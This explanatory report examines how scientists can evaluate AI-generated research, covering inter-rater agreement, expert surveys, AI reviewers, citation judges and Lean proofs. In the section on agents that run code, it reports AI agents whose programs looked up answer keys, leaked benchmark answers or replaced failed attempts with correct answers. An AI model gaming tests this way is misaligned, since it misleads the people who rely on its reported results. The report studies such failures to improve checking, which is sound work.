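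A change in the mix of vesicles can look like a change in how cells pack them. Suppose, as an invented example, that each kidney vesicle carries 10 units of a protein and each lung vesicle carries 2. If 20 percent of the vesicles in the fluid come from the kidney early in pregnancy and the rest come from the lung, the average is 3.6 units per vesicle. If the kidney's share later rises to 60 percent, the average rises to 6.8 units. The average nearly doubles even though neither kidney nor lung cells have changed how much protein they pack into each vesicle.

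The simpler explanation is more plausible because it relies on a process the specialists had independent reason to expect, while the AI's explanation adds a new one. But the specialists didn't test theirs either. Both explanations fit the data, so reanalyzing the same few samples probably can't decide between them. A better test would be to collect vesicles from one tissue at several gestational ages. Their contents should change if cells sort their proteins by age, but stay the same if only the mixture changes.

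Hui found the exercise useful because "it suggested new questions". The AI had also identified possible biomarkers the team had not prioritised, and connected the data to animal studies and tissue atlases in far less time than the weeks people would have needed. Keenan, who manages the school's AI programme, says all three teams encountered unsupported hypotheses and spurious citations. Broad prompts gave the most unexpected ideas, but narrow ones gave more accurate, less novel results, so scientists who ask for surprising ideas should expect to reject more of them.

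### A repeat pattern found by 950 agents

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory earlier that year and that the lab had made its first discovery. There, Claude agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them with experiments. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of an article by James O'Donnell, describes the result and the reaction to it.

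After 21 hours, a system of 950 agents had found a pattern of repeated DNA around an enzyme that biologists already knew. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before. In its announcement, the company compared the pattern to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, which it said had already transformed science and medicine.

Some biologists were angry. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly later publicly agreed. Critics also pointed to earlier work and accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The article grants that narrowing down a huge number of sequences is valuable, but argues that companies should be clear about what they count as a discovery.

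Much of this disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. Anyone with the sequences can check that the repeats exist by searching for them again. A single earlier paper describing the repeats would disprove Anthropic's claim that they are new. To learn what the repeats do, biologists would need laboratory experiments, such as removing them from a living cell, or changing the enzyme beside them, and seeing whether the cell behaves differently. Using the repeats as a tool, as researchers did with CRISPR, would require still more experiments.

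Comparing the pattern to CRISPR implies an importance that only later work could establish. Researchers first noticed CRISPR repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. A resemblance to CRISPR may make a sequence worth testing, but it isn't evidence that the sequence does anything similar. The size of the system isn't evidence either. Its 950 agents can search more sequences than one agent can, but that doesn't make any particular interpretation more likely to be true.

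### Ranking claims before anyone can test them

An AI can propose explanations much faster than a laboratory can test them, so scientists have to decide which ones deserve an experiment. They can first discard any claim that violates a constraint supported by many independent measurements. If an AI proposes an enzyme that releases more energy than its fuel contains, the laboratory doesn't need to make it. A popular theory about how a pathway works is a much weaker reason to reject a claim.

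Sample size matters most when an AI has searched through many variables. Suppose a study measures 2,000 proteins in five samples from different gestational ages. If the proteins vary at random, each has a 1 in 120 chance of rising in exact order of age, because five values can come in 120 orders. About 17 of the 2,000 proteins would appear to rise steadily with age by chance. With ten samples there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so probably none would. A scientist should therefore ask how many patterns the AI examined before it chose the one it reported.

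It also helps to write down the rival explanations and look for an experiment for which they predict different results, since one for which they all predict the same result can't separate them. Adam, the robot that studied yeast genes, chose its experiments this way. The amniotic-fluid hypothesis is easier to test than many AI proposals because an experiment on a single tissue could disprove it. A claim that protein sorting "plays a role in development" would be compatible with almost any result, so no experiment could count strongly for or against it.

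A laboratory may also reasonably consider cost, running a cheap test of an unlikely claim before an expensive test of a likely one. Rerunning an analysis or searching for a confounding variable usually costs less than running a new experiment.

Agreement with the literature can't replace this work, although a scientist or software can check it quickly. A language model learns from the literature, so its false claims tend to agree with published opinion too. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are true, and 18 of the true claims and 64 of the 80 false ones agree with most papers. Keeping only the 82 claims that agree would raise the share of true claims from 20 percent to just 22 percent.

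Now suppose that each claim leads to a risky prediction, which holds for 18 of the 20 true claims and 8 of the 80 false ones. Of the 26 claims that pass this check, 69 percent are true. These numbers are invented, but any check is informative to the extent that true claims pass it more often than false ones do.

Most mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so every failed proof reached the conclusion that experts expected, just as Alpöge's did. Mathematicians also generally believed the unit-distance conjecture, but OpenAI's model disproved it. An evaluator who graded that answer by its agreement with the literature would have marked a correct result wrong.

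By definition, published work doesn't contradict a frontier claim, but it may still lead scientists to strongly expect a particular answer. Some true discoveries even overturn a published finding. When an AI's claim conflicts with the literature, a scientist should trace the expected answer back to its evidence. If it rests on repeated, independent measurements, the AI is probably wrong. If many papers repeat one old measurement or an untested assumption, the claim is worth testing in an experiment. José Penadés's group, for example, later disproved its own 2023 assumption about where cf-PICIs get their tails.

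## How far can the experts' own verdicts be trusted?

Outside mathematics, most evaluations of research AI end with a specialist deciding whether a statement is supported, an idea is promising or a paper should be rejected. A simple test of such a verdict is whether a second specialist agrees.

The percentage of cases in which two graders agree can be misleading, because graders who accept nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

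kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Suppose two graders judge 100 statements. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and they disagree on 20, with each accepting 10 that the other rejects. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each grader accepts 80 statements and rejects 20, so if they had decided at random in those proportions, they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the statements and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

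If the graders had instead both accepted 40 and both rejected 40, observed agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would be 0.60. A reader therefore needs to know how common each verdict was. Kappa doesn't measure accuracy, since two graders who overlook the same errors can still agree perfectly.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees with no reviewers in common. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 one. The kappas in the table were calculated from the published counts.

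| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 figures count as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, kappa falls to 0.31.

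Many of the split papers were borderline. The 2021 organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the 203 split papers. Leaders said the paper could have gone either way in 48 percent of responses, stood by the original decision in 45 percent, and conceded that the other committee was right in 7 percent. Some disagreements were more serious, because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed.

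Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for how harsh each reviewer is, about half of the variation in review scores is personal opinion that a paper's other reviewers don't share. When they checked citations seven years later, they found no significant correlation with review scores among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this difference may arise because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the finding is a reason to trust experts more when they call an AI's paper poor than when they rank it among good ones.

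Better agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if two committees both accepted papers for having many references, their decisions would be consistent but wrong. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models agree with each other more than human committees do, especially when the models come from the same family, but this may be because related models share the same preferences.

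These figures apply to verdicts on whole papers, which include opinions about novelty and importance. Specialists should agree more often about whether a source contains a particular number.

### Thousands of scientists rate AI ideas

The largest study of expert opinion on AI ideas is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which scientists rated AI hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine, with fewer in chemistry and the social sciences. They used a language model to extract each paper's scientific puzzle, background and hypotheses. Then 26 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1, proposed hypotheses after seeing only the puzzle and background. Each author received five clearly different AI hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 for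 novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them.

The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 of them (6 percent) took part. After giving a comprehension test and removing careless or incomplete answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. Respondents resembled non-respondents in academic age, publications, citations and earlier work involving AI, and weighting the answers to represent everyone invited barely changed the results. But the team did not know what non-respondents thought of AI, and those opinions could easily affect who answers an email about AI-written ideas. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), an earlier study with 110 research group leaders, acknowledges the same limitation.

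Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. The closer an AI hypothesis was to the author's, the more feasible and probable the author found it, and the less novel. Some of this may reflect knowledge rather than vanity, since many authors had already tested their own hypothesis by the time they posted a paper and so had evidence about similar ideas. But even among ideas they rated equally novel, feasible and probable, they were more willing to pursue those closer to their own, which their knowledge of the evidence doesn't easily explain.

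The experts also preferred likely ideas to novel ones. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to pursue an idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. This preference is sensible for someone choosing their next project, because failed experiments are expensive, but it makes willingness to pursue an idea a poor measure of how much science would gain from testing it.

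Social scientists gave the AI hypotheses the lowest ratings for all three qualities, while medical researchers were the most willing to pursue them. The differences between fields were small, and Bao and colleagues have not established that a 6 means the same to a psychologist as to a biologist. The most-cited scientists were about 0.16 points less willing to pursue AI hypotheses than the least-cited, and the gap was about half a point in the social sciences. Yet the most-cited scientists rated the quality of the hypotheses much as others did. Senior scientists may distrust AI, or they may have less capacity to take on anyone's suggestions. The study can't separate these explanations because all the respondents knew AI had written the hypotheses.

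The "no" in the paper's title refers partly to hypotheses that predict no effect. Human authors proposed such hypotheses in 0.8 percent of papers, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4 percent. The "no" also refers to models used as judges. Three models rated the hypotheses with the same instructions as the scientists and gave mostly upper-middle scores, even to ideas the scientists considered weak. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The two models that also rated the human authors' hypotheses rated the AI ones as more novel. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the human ones 4.36.

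A model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In 69 percent of pairs of biology hypotheses rated by the same person, it picked the one that person considered more novel. Bao and colleagues compare this with the 61 percent of cases in which independent conference reviewers ranked two papers in the same order. The comparison is loose, because those reviewers judged whole papers, mostly at computing conferences. The survey can't provide a better baseline because it generally had only one rater per hypothesis, so nobody can calculate a kappa for the scientists or say how far 0.35 falls short of the correlation between two experts.

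### Guessing who wrote a research plan

A smaller study at Kavli IPMU, a physics institute at the University of Tokyo, did hide who wrote what. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues describe it in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. For each of eight projects in physics, astrophysics and cosmology, an expert supplied a title, background and goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan, as did mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The researchers gave all 32 plans the same format and used ChatGPT to correct the grammar of the human ones. Four faculty members and senior postdocs then guessed who wrote each plan and scored it from 1 to 5.

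The reviewers correctly identified 79 percent of the AI plans and 72 percent of the human ones, but individual accuracy ranged from 59 to 88 percent. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited nothing or had a timeline in round numbers. They took specific citations and odd jargon such as "blobs" as signs of a human. They applied these clues inconsistently, and one reviewer guessed AI partly because they had "already selected two humans". Two models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, identified all 32 plans correctly, and their responses included similar clues.

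The human reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. With only eight human plans, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few tenths of a point. The AI reviewers scored the human plans about the same as the human reviewers did, but Claude gave the AI plans 4.47 and ChatGPT gave them 4.41. Neither favoured plans from its own company's models.

Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias. The gap was large for clarity and structure and smallest for whether the methods suited the goal, which fits a preference for polished presentation. But nobody carried out the plans, so the scores don't show whether the human or the AI reviewers judged them more accurately.

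The similar averages also hide differences between projects. Human reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, while one thin plan about gravitational waves scored only 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Much of this correlation follows from how they calculated the lead, which was by subtracting the human plan's score.

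### Ratings before and after the work

Chenglei Si's team compared experts' ratings of research ideas before and after someone carried them out. The earlier ratings come from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which experts rated ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than human ones. For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models.

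The researchers chose topics they knew, and the team then randomly assigned each researcher an idea without revealing its source. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. The results were graded by 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

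| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

From proposal to finished paper, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria. Reviewers may judge a finished paper more strictly than a proposal, but that would have affected the human ideas too. The AI ideas' final scores were lower than the human ideas' on every criterion, although these differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point.

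Scores for the proposed ideas hardly predicted scores for the completed work. The correlation for overall quality was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. Noise explains part of this, since even the average scores from two NeurIPS committees reading the same finished papers correlated at only about 0.55 to 0.59. The samples were also small. The reviewers' comments suggest that scores also changed because, at the proposal stage, reviewers often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures and high computing costs.

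Some AI proposals also included more work than the researchers could carry out. Six called for people to evaluate the output, sometimes native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. One reviewer had singled out such a plan as a possible major contribution. Excluding all six ideas did not change the main result.

The study is good evidence that experts overestimated this agent's ideas, but it doesn't show that they would overestimate ideas from late-2026 models, or ideas in fields where a test takes years.

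### What protects a verdict, and at what cost

Experts misjudge AI output for several reasons, and a remedy for one often leaves the others in place.

| Source of error | Blinding | Several graders | Criteria fixed in advance | Delayed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited expertise | No help | Helps if they know different things | Helps a little | Helps |
| Fluent prose | No help | Helps a little | Helps if they separate style from substance | Helps |
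| Knowledge of authorship | Helps unless graders guess | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Attachment to one's own approach | Helps a little | Helps if their approaches differ | Helps | Helps |
| Financial or career stake | Helps a little | Helps if some are outsiders | Helps | Helps |

Blinding usually takes little effort, and there is good evidence that names influence reviewers. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes a controlled experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, in which reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions. It also recounts how Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published articles to the same psychology journals with invented low-status affiliations. The journals rejected eight of the nine that were reviewed again. Some of those eight would probably have been rejected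 under their real affiliations too, since a second committee at NeurIPS rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

Blinding can fail because graders can recognize AI output from the writing, as they often did in Tokyo. It can also exclude the best-informed graders, such as those in the shadow evaluations, who had set the questions. Hiding authorship from them would have required human papers on the same questions, which would have taken months of work.

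Several graders are most useful when they know different things, because one may find an error that the others miss. Averaging their scores can hide that error, so someone has to follow up a serious objection even if only one grader raises it. In 2021, for example, the NeurIPS organisers rejected four papers because of what they considered a fatal flaw, although one committee had accepted them. Extra graders help less when they all tend to overlook the same thing, such as citation details, which most experts don't check.

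Averaging also reduces the effect of personal opinion. If half of the variation in one reviewer's score is personal opinion, and reviewers are independent, the averages of two groups of *k* reviewers should correlate at *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.75 for three reviewers and 0.90 for nine. The 2014 committees had at least three reviewers per paper, but their averages correlated at only 0.55, perhaps because reviewers of the same paper influenced one another. Discussion raised the correlation between the 2021 committees only from 0.575 to 0.586. Reviewing a tenth of the papers twice added about 10 percent to the conference's workload, so reviewing every paper twice would roughly double it.

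Researchers can be strongly attached to their own work. NeurIPS authors in 2021 typically gave their papers a 70 percent chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 26 percent. A grader with a favourite approach may likewise mark down an AI for choosing another. Writing the criteria before anyone sees the output makes this harder, and scoring methods separately from clarity limits the influence of fluent prose. Writing criteria takes some time but little money. However, fixed criteria, like the NASA checklist, can miss an error nobody anticipated.

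Preregistration, publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, also makes it harder to present a disappointing result as a success. Si and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that human and AI ideas would score differently after researchers had carried them out. When they counted each of the 181 reviews separately, human ideas scored significantly higher on four of five criteria, but when they counted each idea once, no difference was significant. They reported both analyses and said they could not confirm the hypothesis.

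A company that evaluates its own product has a financial stake in the result, and it can still choose which outputs the graders see even if they are blinded. It helps more if the company commits to a random sample beforehand and outsiders do the grading. Other ties are less direct. One of Bao's co-authors is affiliated with Google, whose models were in the survey. Google also helped to fund the Tokyo study, and all four of that study's human reviewers were also its co-authors. Such ties don't prove that a verdict is wrong, and both studies criticise AI reviewers, including one of Google's.

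Delaying judgement until an idea has been carried out is the most expensive remedy. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and gave them up to three months to finish. Reviewers received $50 per review. The total was about $2,850 per idea before computing costs, of which reviews made up only about $210. People still had to grade the resulting papers, so the final scores contain some of the same noise as any other review. Waiting is most worthwhile when the work will produce a result that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, such as whether a new method beats the existing ones.

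## Can AI take over the checking?

Expert verdicts are slow and expensive, and a second expert often disagrees, so conferences and journals have begun to use AI for part of the checking. AAAI-26, an AI conference, ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. Most tests of AI reviewers have only compared their scores with human scores, which is a weak standard when human committees disagree about so many papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead asked scientists to judge each criticism in human and AI reviews separately.

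### Scientists rate the reviewers

Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers, 73 from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals. For each paper, the submitted manuscript and the official reviews were public. In December 2025, agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts. They could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for sites that might hold the published paper or its reviews. Each agent could raise at most five criticisms per paper.

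Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields. They first decided whether each criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated, and had to answer no if they had even slight doubt. If it was correct, they judged whether it was significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant. They judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence only if the point was at least marginally significant. This order stops a reviewer from earning credit for carefully documenting a mistaken or trivial point. A criticism that got the top rating at all three stages counted as "fully positive".

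GPT-5.2's criticisms received 442 ratings, of which 384 were "correct", 260 were also "significant", and 259 passed all three stages. Criticisms from the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper received 1,139 ratings, of which 1,066 were "correct", 570 were also "significant", and 544 passed all three stages. The table's averages weight every paper equally.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Well evidenced | Fully positive |
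|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer overall by a statistically significant margin, while the other two models roughly tied with that reviewer. All three models had a higher share of incorrect criticisms than the reviewer did. GPT-5.2 still came out ahead because its correct criticisms were more often about something important.

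The limit of five criticisms probably helped GPT-5.2. The agents had instructions to raise only significant issues, whereas human reviewers had no limit and often list small corrections too, which lowers their percentage. The top-rated humans supplied about twice as many fully positive criticisms as GPT-5.2. The lead also depends on ratings of significance, the judgement that experts make least consistently. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed about its significance only 60 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for correctness.

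The rating sheets showed which reviews were written by AI, so the grading was not blind, and nobody knows whether this favoured the AI or the human reviewers. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6 percent of cases.

### What AI reviewers miss and what they catch

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' 260 comments about AI weaknesses into 16 recurring types. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them.

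Another 37 comments were about reviewers reporting that something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation and several lines of text that did so. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the way agents summarise earlier material when they run out of room, which can lose details. Other comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and long reviews that didn't specify what to change.

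The agents were also more thorough than people at some tedious work. For one physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared the main formula with the written algorithm and the code, and found that readers could not tell which version the authors had used. The expert was impressed and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes too long. About 26 percent of the AI criticisms were not raised by any human, and 82 percent of those were correct.

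### Why more AI reviewers add less than they seem to

Two AI reviewers of the same paper are more likely to find the same problems than two human reviewers are. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers, 21 percent of AI–AI pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3 percent of human–human pairs. The team used GPT-5.4 to identify matching pairs, then corrected the totals for its error rate on 164 pairs that people had labelled.

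Suppose a paper has 100 errors and each reviewer catches 60. If three reviewers miss errors independently, all three will miss 100 × 0.4³, or about 6. Now suppose the reviewers are AI models, 25 of the errors are of a kind that no current model notices, and each model catches 80 percent of the other 75. Each model still catches 60 errors, but three of them together miss the 25 plus 75 × 0.2³, or about 26. Adding more models would hardly reduce that number, because they would all miss the same 25.

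Kim and colleagues compared panels of three reviewers on 53 papers. Panels of three humans raised 11.5 unique criticisms per paper (ones that only one panel member raised), while panels of three AIs raised 3.1. The five-item limit explains part of the gap, but only 24 percent of the AI panel's criticisms were unique, compared with 45 percent of the human panel's. Replacing one human with an AI left the number of unique, fully positive criticisms at 3.9 per paper, but replacing all three reduced it to 1.8.

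Models that grade reviews agree with each other too. The team had three newer models judge 908 criticisms that two scientists had already rated. Any two models agreed on significance 85 to 89 percent of the time, but a model and a scientist agreed only 54 to 65 percent of the time. An editor could easily mistake the same verdict from three models for three independent opinions.

The models may also share weaknesses with the AI reviewers. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 criticisms that both scientists had rejected. AI reviewers had written 10 of those 13, but only 37 percent of the full set. Precise technical language seemed to persuade the model even when the paper contradicted the criticism.

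### Judges of citations

Checking whether a source supports a claim looks easier to automate, because the judge only has to compare the claim with a page. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this task in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They used one long report on 25 subjects, from Antarctic penguins to quantum computing, and altered roughly 60 percent of its claims. One altered claim described a Taylor series, which approximates a function, as a finite sum, but cited a calculus textbook that defines it as infinite. A good judge should find that the textbook is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

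Other models helped to produce the reference answers. Six models judged all 624 claim-citation pairs on both questions, and all six agreed on 870 of the 1,248 decisions. A human reviewer then examined every decision and settled the other 378. The reviewer confirmed the unanimous verdicts, but a person who sees six matching answers may hesitate to overrule them, so a mistake that all six made could have survived.

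Two of those six models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges tested. GPT-5-mini came first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 came first on factual support, though the latter's lead was within the margin of error. Leung and colleagues argue that the overlap between the two groups doesn't explain their main findings, partly because a person decided the 378 disputed cases. On those cases, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Claude Opus 4.6 on factual support.

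The judges rejected about 86 percent of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the blatant ones. Their main error was rejecting claims that the source did support, which they did 18 to 47 percent of the time, depending on the model. Onweller and colleagues used the same kind of judge on deep-research reports, so some of the citations they counted as failures may have been sound. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price didn't predict accuracy.

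These judges could at least read the cited page. When Xu and colleagues asked chatbots whether references were real, most did worse than guessing. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tested what access to citation data changes. Its judges were DeepSeek-V3 and two small, low-cost models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all from 2024. Each judge rated 108 answers about rare neuromuscular diseases on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well a reader could verify them.

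GPT-4.1 had written a third of the answers from memory and a third from source documents without identifiers. The remaining third came from the team's own system, which gives GPT-4.1 facts linked to PubMed records. Only the last group had usable citations, but the judges gave the three groups similar average scores of 4.34, 4.58 and 4.59. Their agreement was slightly worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.09 (a measure like kappa that works for more than two graders). The team then gave the judges a report on which PubMed identifiers existed and whether they were relevant. The average scores became 1.38, 1.43 and 4.65, and alpha rose to 0.89.

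The first alpha may be low partly because nearly all the scores were high, which left little variation to agree on. The second is less impressive than it looks, since the judges could practically read the answer in the report. Newer models with a search tool could have looked up the identifiers themselves. Still, the judges rated how well referenced an answer looked, and neurologists who graded the answers blind noticed a difference that the judges missed.

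Better agreement among the judges didn't clearly bring them closer to the neurologists. On 72 answers, the correlation between the judges' and two neurologists' verifiability scores was 0.30 before the report and 0.25 after it. With a different pair of neurologists and fewer answers, the correlation after the report was 0.73.

The wording of an automated check can matter as much as the model. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare 200 of their system's claims with the cited abstracts and report 99 percent "claim-support agreement", which counts every claim the abstract did not contradict. Only 53 percent of the claims followed from the abstract, though the full papers may support some of the others.

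### Agents that run the code

A checker can do more than read if the evidence includes code and data. Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors tried this on a large scale in *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Torres (2026) lists in *No. 036* as a preprint dated 19 November 2026. For twelve weeks, AI agents in 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of the experiments were on small language models, so other agents could rerun them.

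*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that AI referees performed differently with and without the code. Referees that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions openly stated the limitation, but the referees could not tell an admitted weakness from a hidden one.

When the credits ran out and the referees stopped working, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting papers and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell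 from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Running code also showed which criticisms mattered. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. An editor who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed those 24.

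Agents that recomputed main findings from saved output files reproduced every claim they tested. This shows that the papers reported their files accurately, but the experiments that produced the files could still be unsound. The agents were much worse at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents presented thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a discovery about self-improving AI.

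Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that AI agents' research was more rigorous than human work but less novel. There is reason to doubt the rigour scores, because they come from two Gemini models that read only the text. In the same project, all 21 text-only judges that the researchers tested failed a basic check with scrambled text. The agents' overall lead over the human papers also came entirely from one of the 35 laboratories.

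### Letting Lean check the reasoning

Rerunning code can't show whether a conclusion follows from the results. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, propose to check that inference in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. An agent turns a scientific question into a mathematical model and lists every assumption it needs. It then writes a proof that the answer follows from the model and assumptions, and Lean checks each step. A scientist reads the assumptions and the conclusion, and either approves them or sends them back.

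The team tried this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on four simple problems: predicting the colour of the next ball from a box, estimating the fish in a lake, timing the salt in heating water, and predicting how coffee cools. Both agents produced correct answers with accepted proofs for all four. The eight proofs totalled 2,277 lines, of which a person had to read 292, or about 13 percent. Some proofs needed several rounds of review, and one of the fish proofs needed six.

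The ball-drawing problem shows why a person has to read those lines. Someone has drawn ten balls from a box of 50, and all ten are black. In similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that standard deviation describes the finished boxes, a standard model (the beta-binomial) gives the next ball a 0.82 chance of being black. If it describes the process that fills the boxes, the same model gives 0.84. Lean would accept a correct proof of either answer, because it checks only what follows from the assumptions.

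In real research, the gap between two reasonable assumptions can be much larger. Medvedev and colleagues point out that scientists usually generalise from observations to a theory, which no amount of data can prove without further assumptions. They conclude that a person must approve those assumptions. Their experiment doesn't measure how well people judge assumptions, since the problems were easy and nobody planted a bad one to see whether the reviewer would notice. The reviewer must also be able to read Lean, which few scientists can.

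### A division of labour

These results suggest using ordinary software first, to settle whatever has a definite answer. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that writes and checks papers, uses code to determine whether recomputing a number gives the same result and whether a quotation appears in the source. Software can also look up references and retractions, rerun analyses and compile proofs. But it needs the right materials, and Ding and colleagues found that most research systems don't come with the records needed to reproduce a run.

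A language model then compares each remaining claim with its source. It should return the passage it relied on so that a person can check the verdict quickly, and "unsure" should be an allowed verdict. A model from a different company may share fewer blind spots with the model that wrote the text.

The specialist then receives everything the model flagged or marked as uncertain. Some claims should go to the specialist regardless of the model's verdict: interpretations, claims of novelty, the assumptions behind a proof, and anything that would be costly or dangerous if wrong. The model should not delete items it rates poorly. When Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to remove weak criticisms from the human panels' reviews, the number of unique, fully positive criticisms fell from 3.9 to 1.9 per paper.

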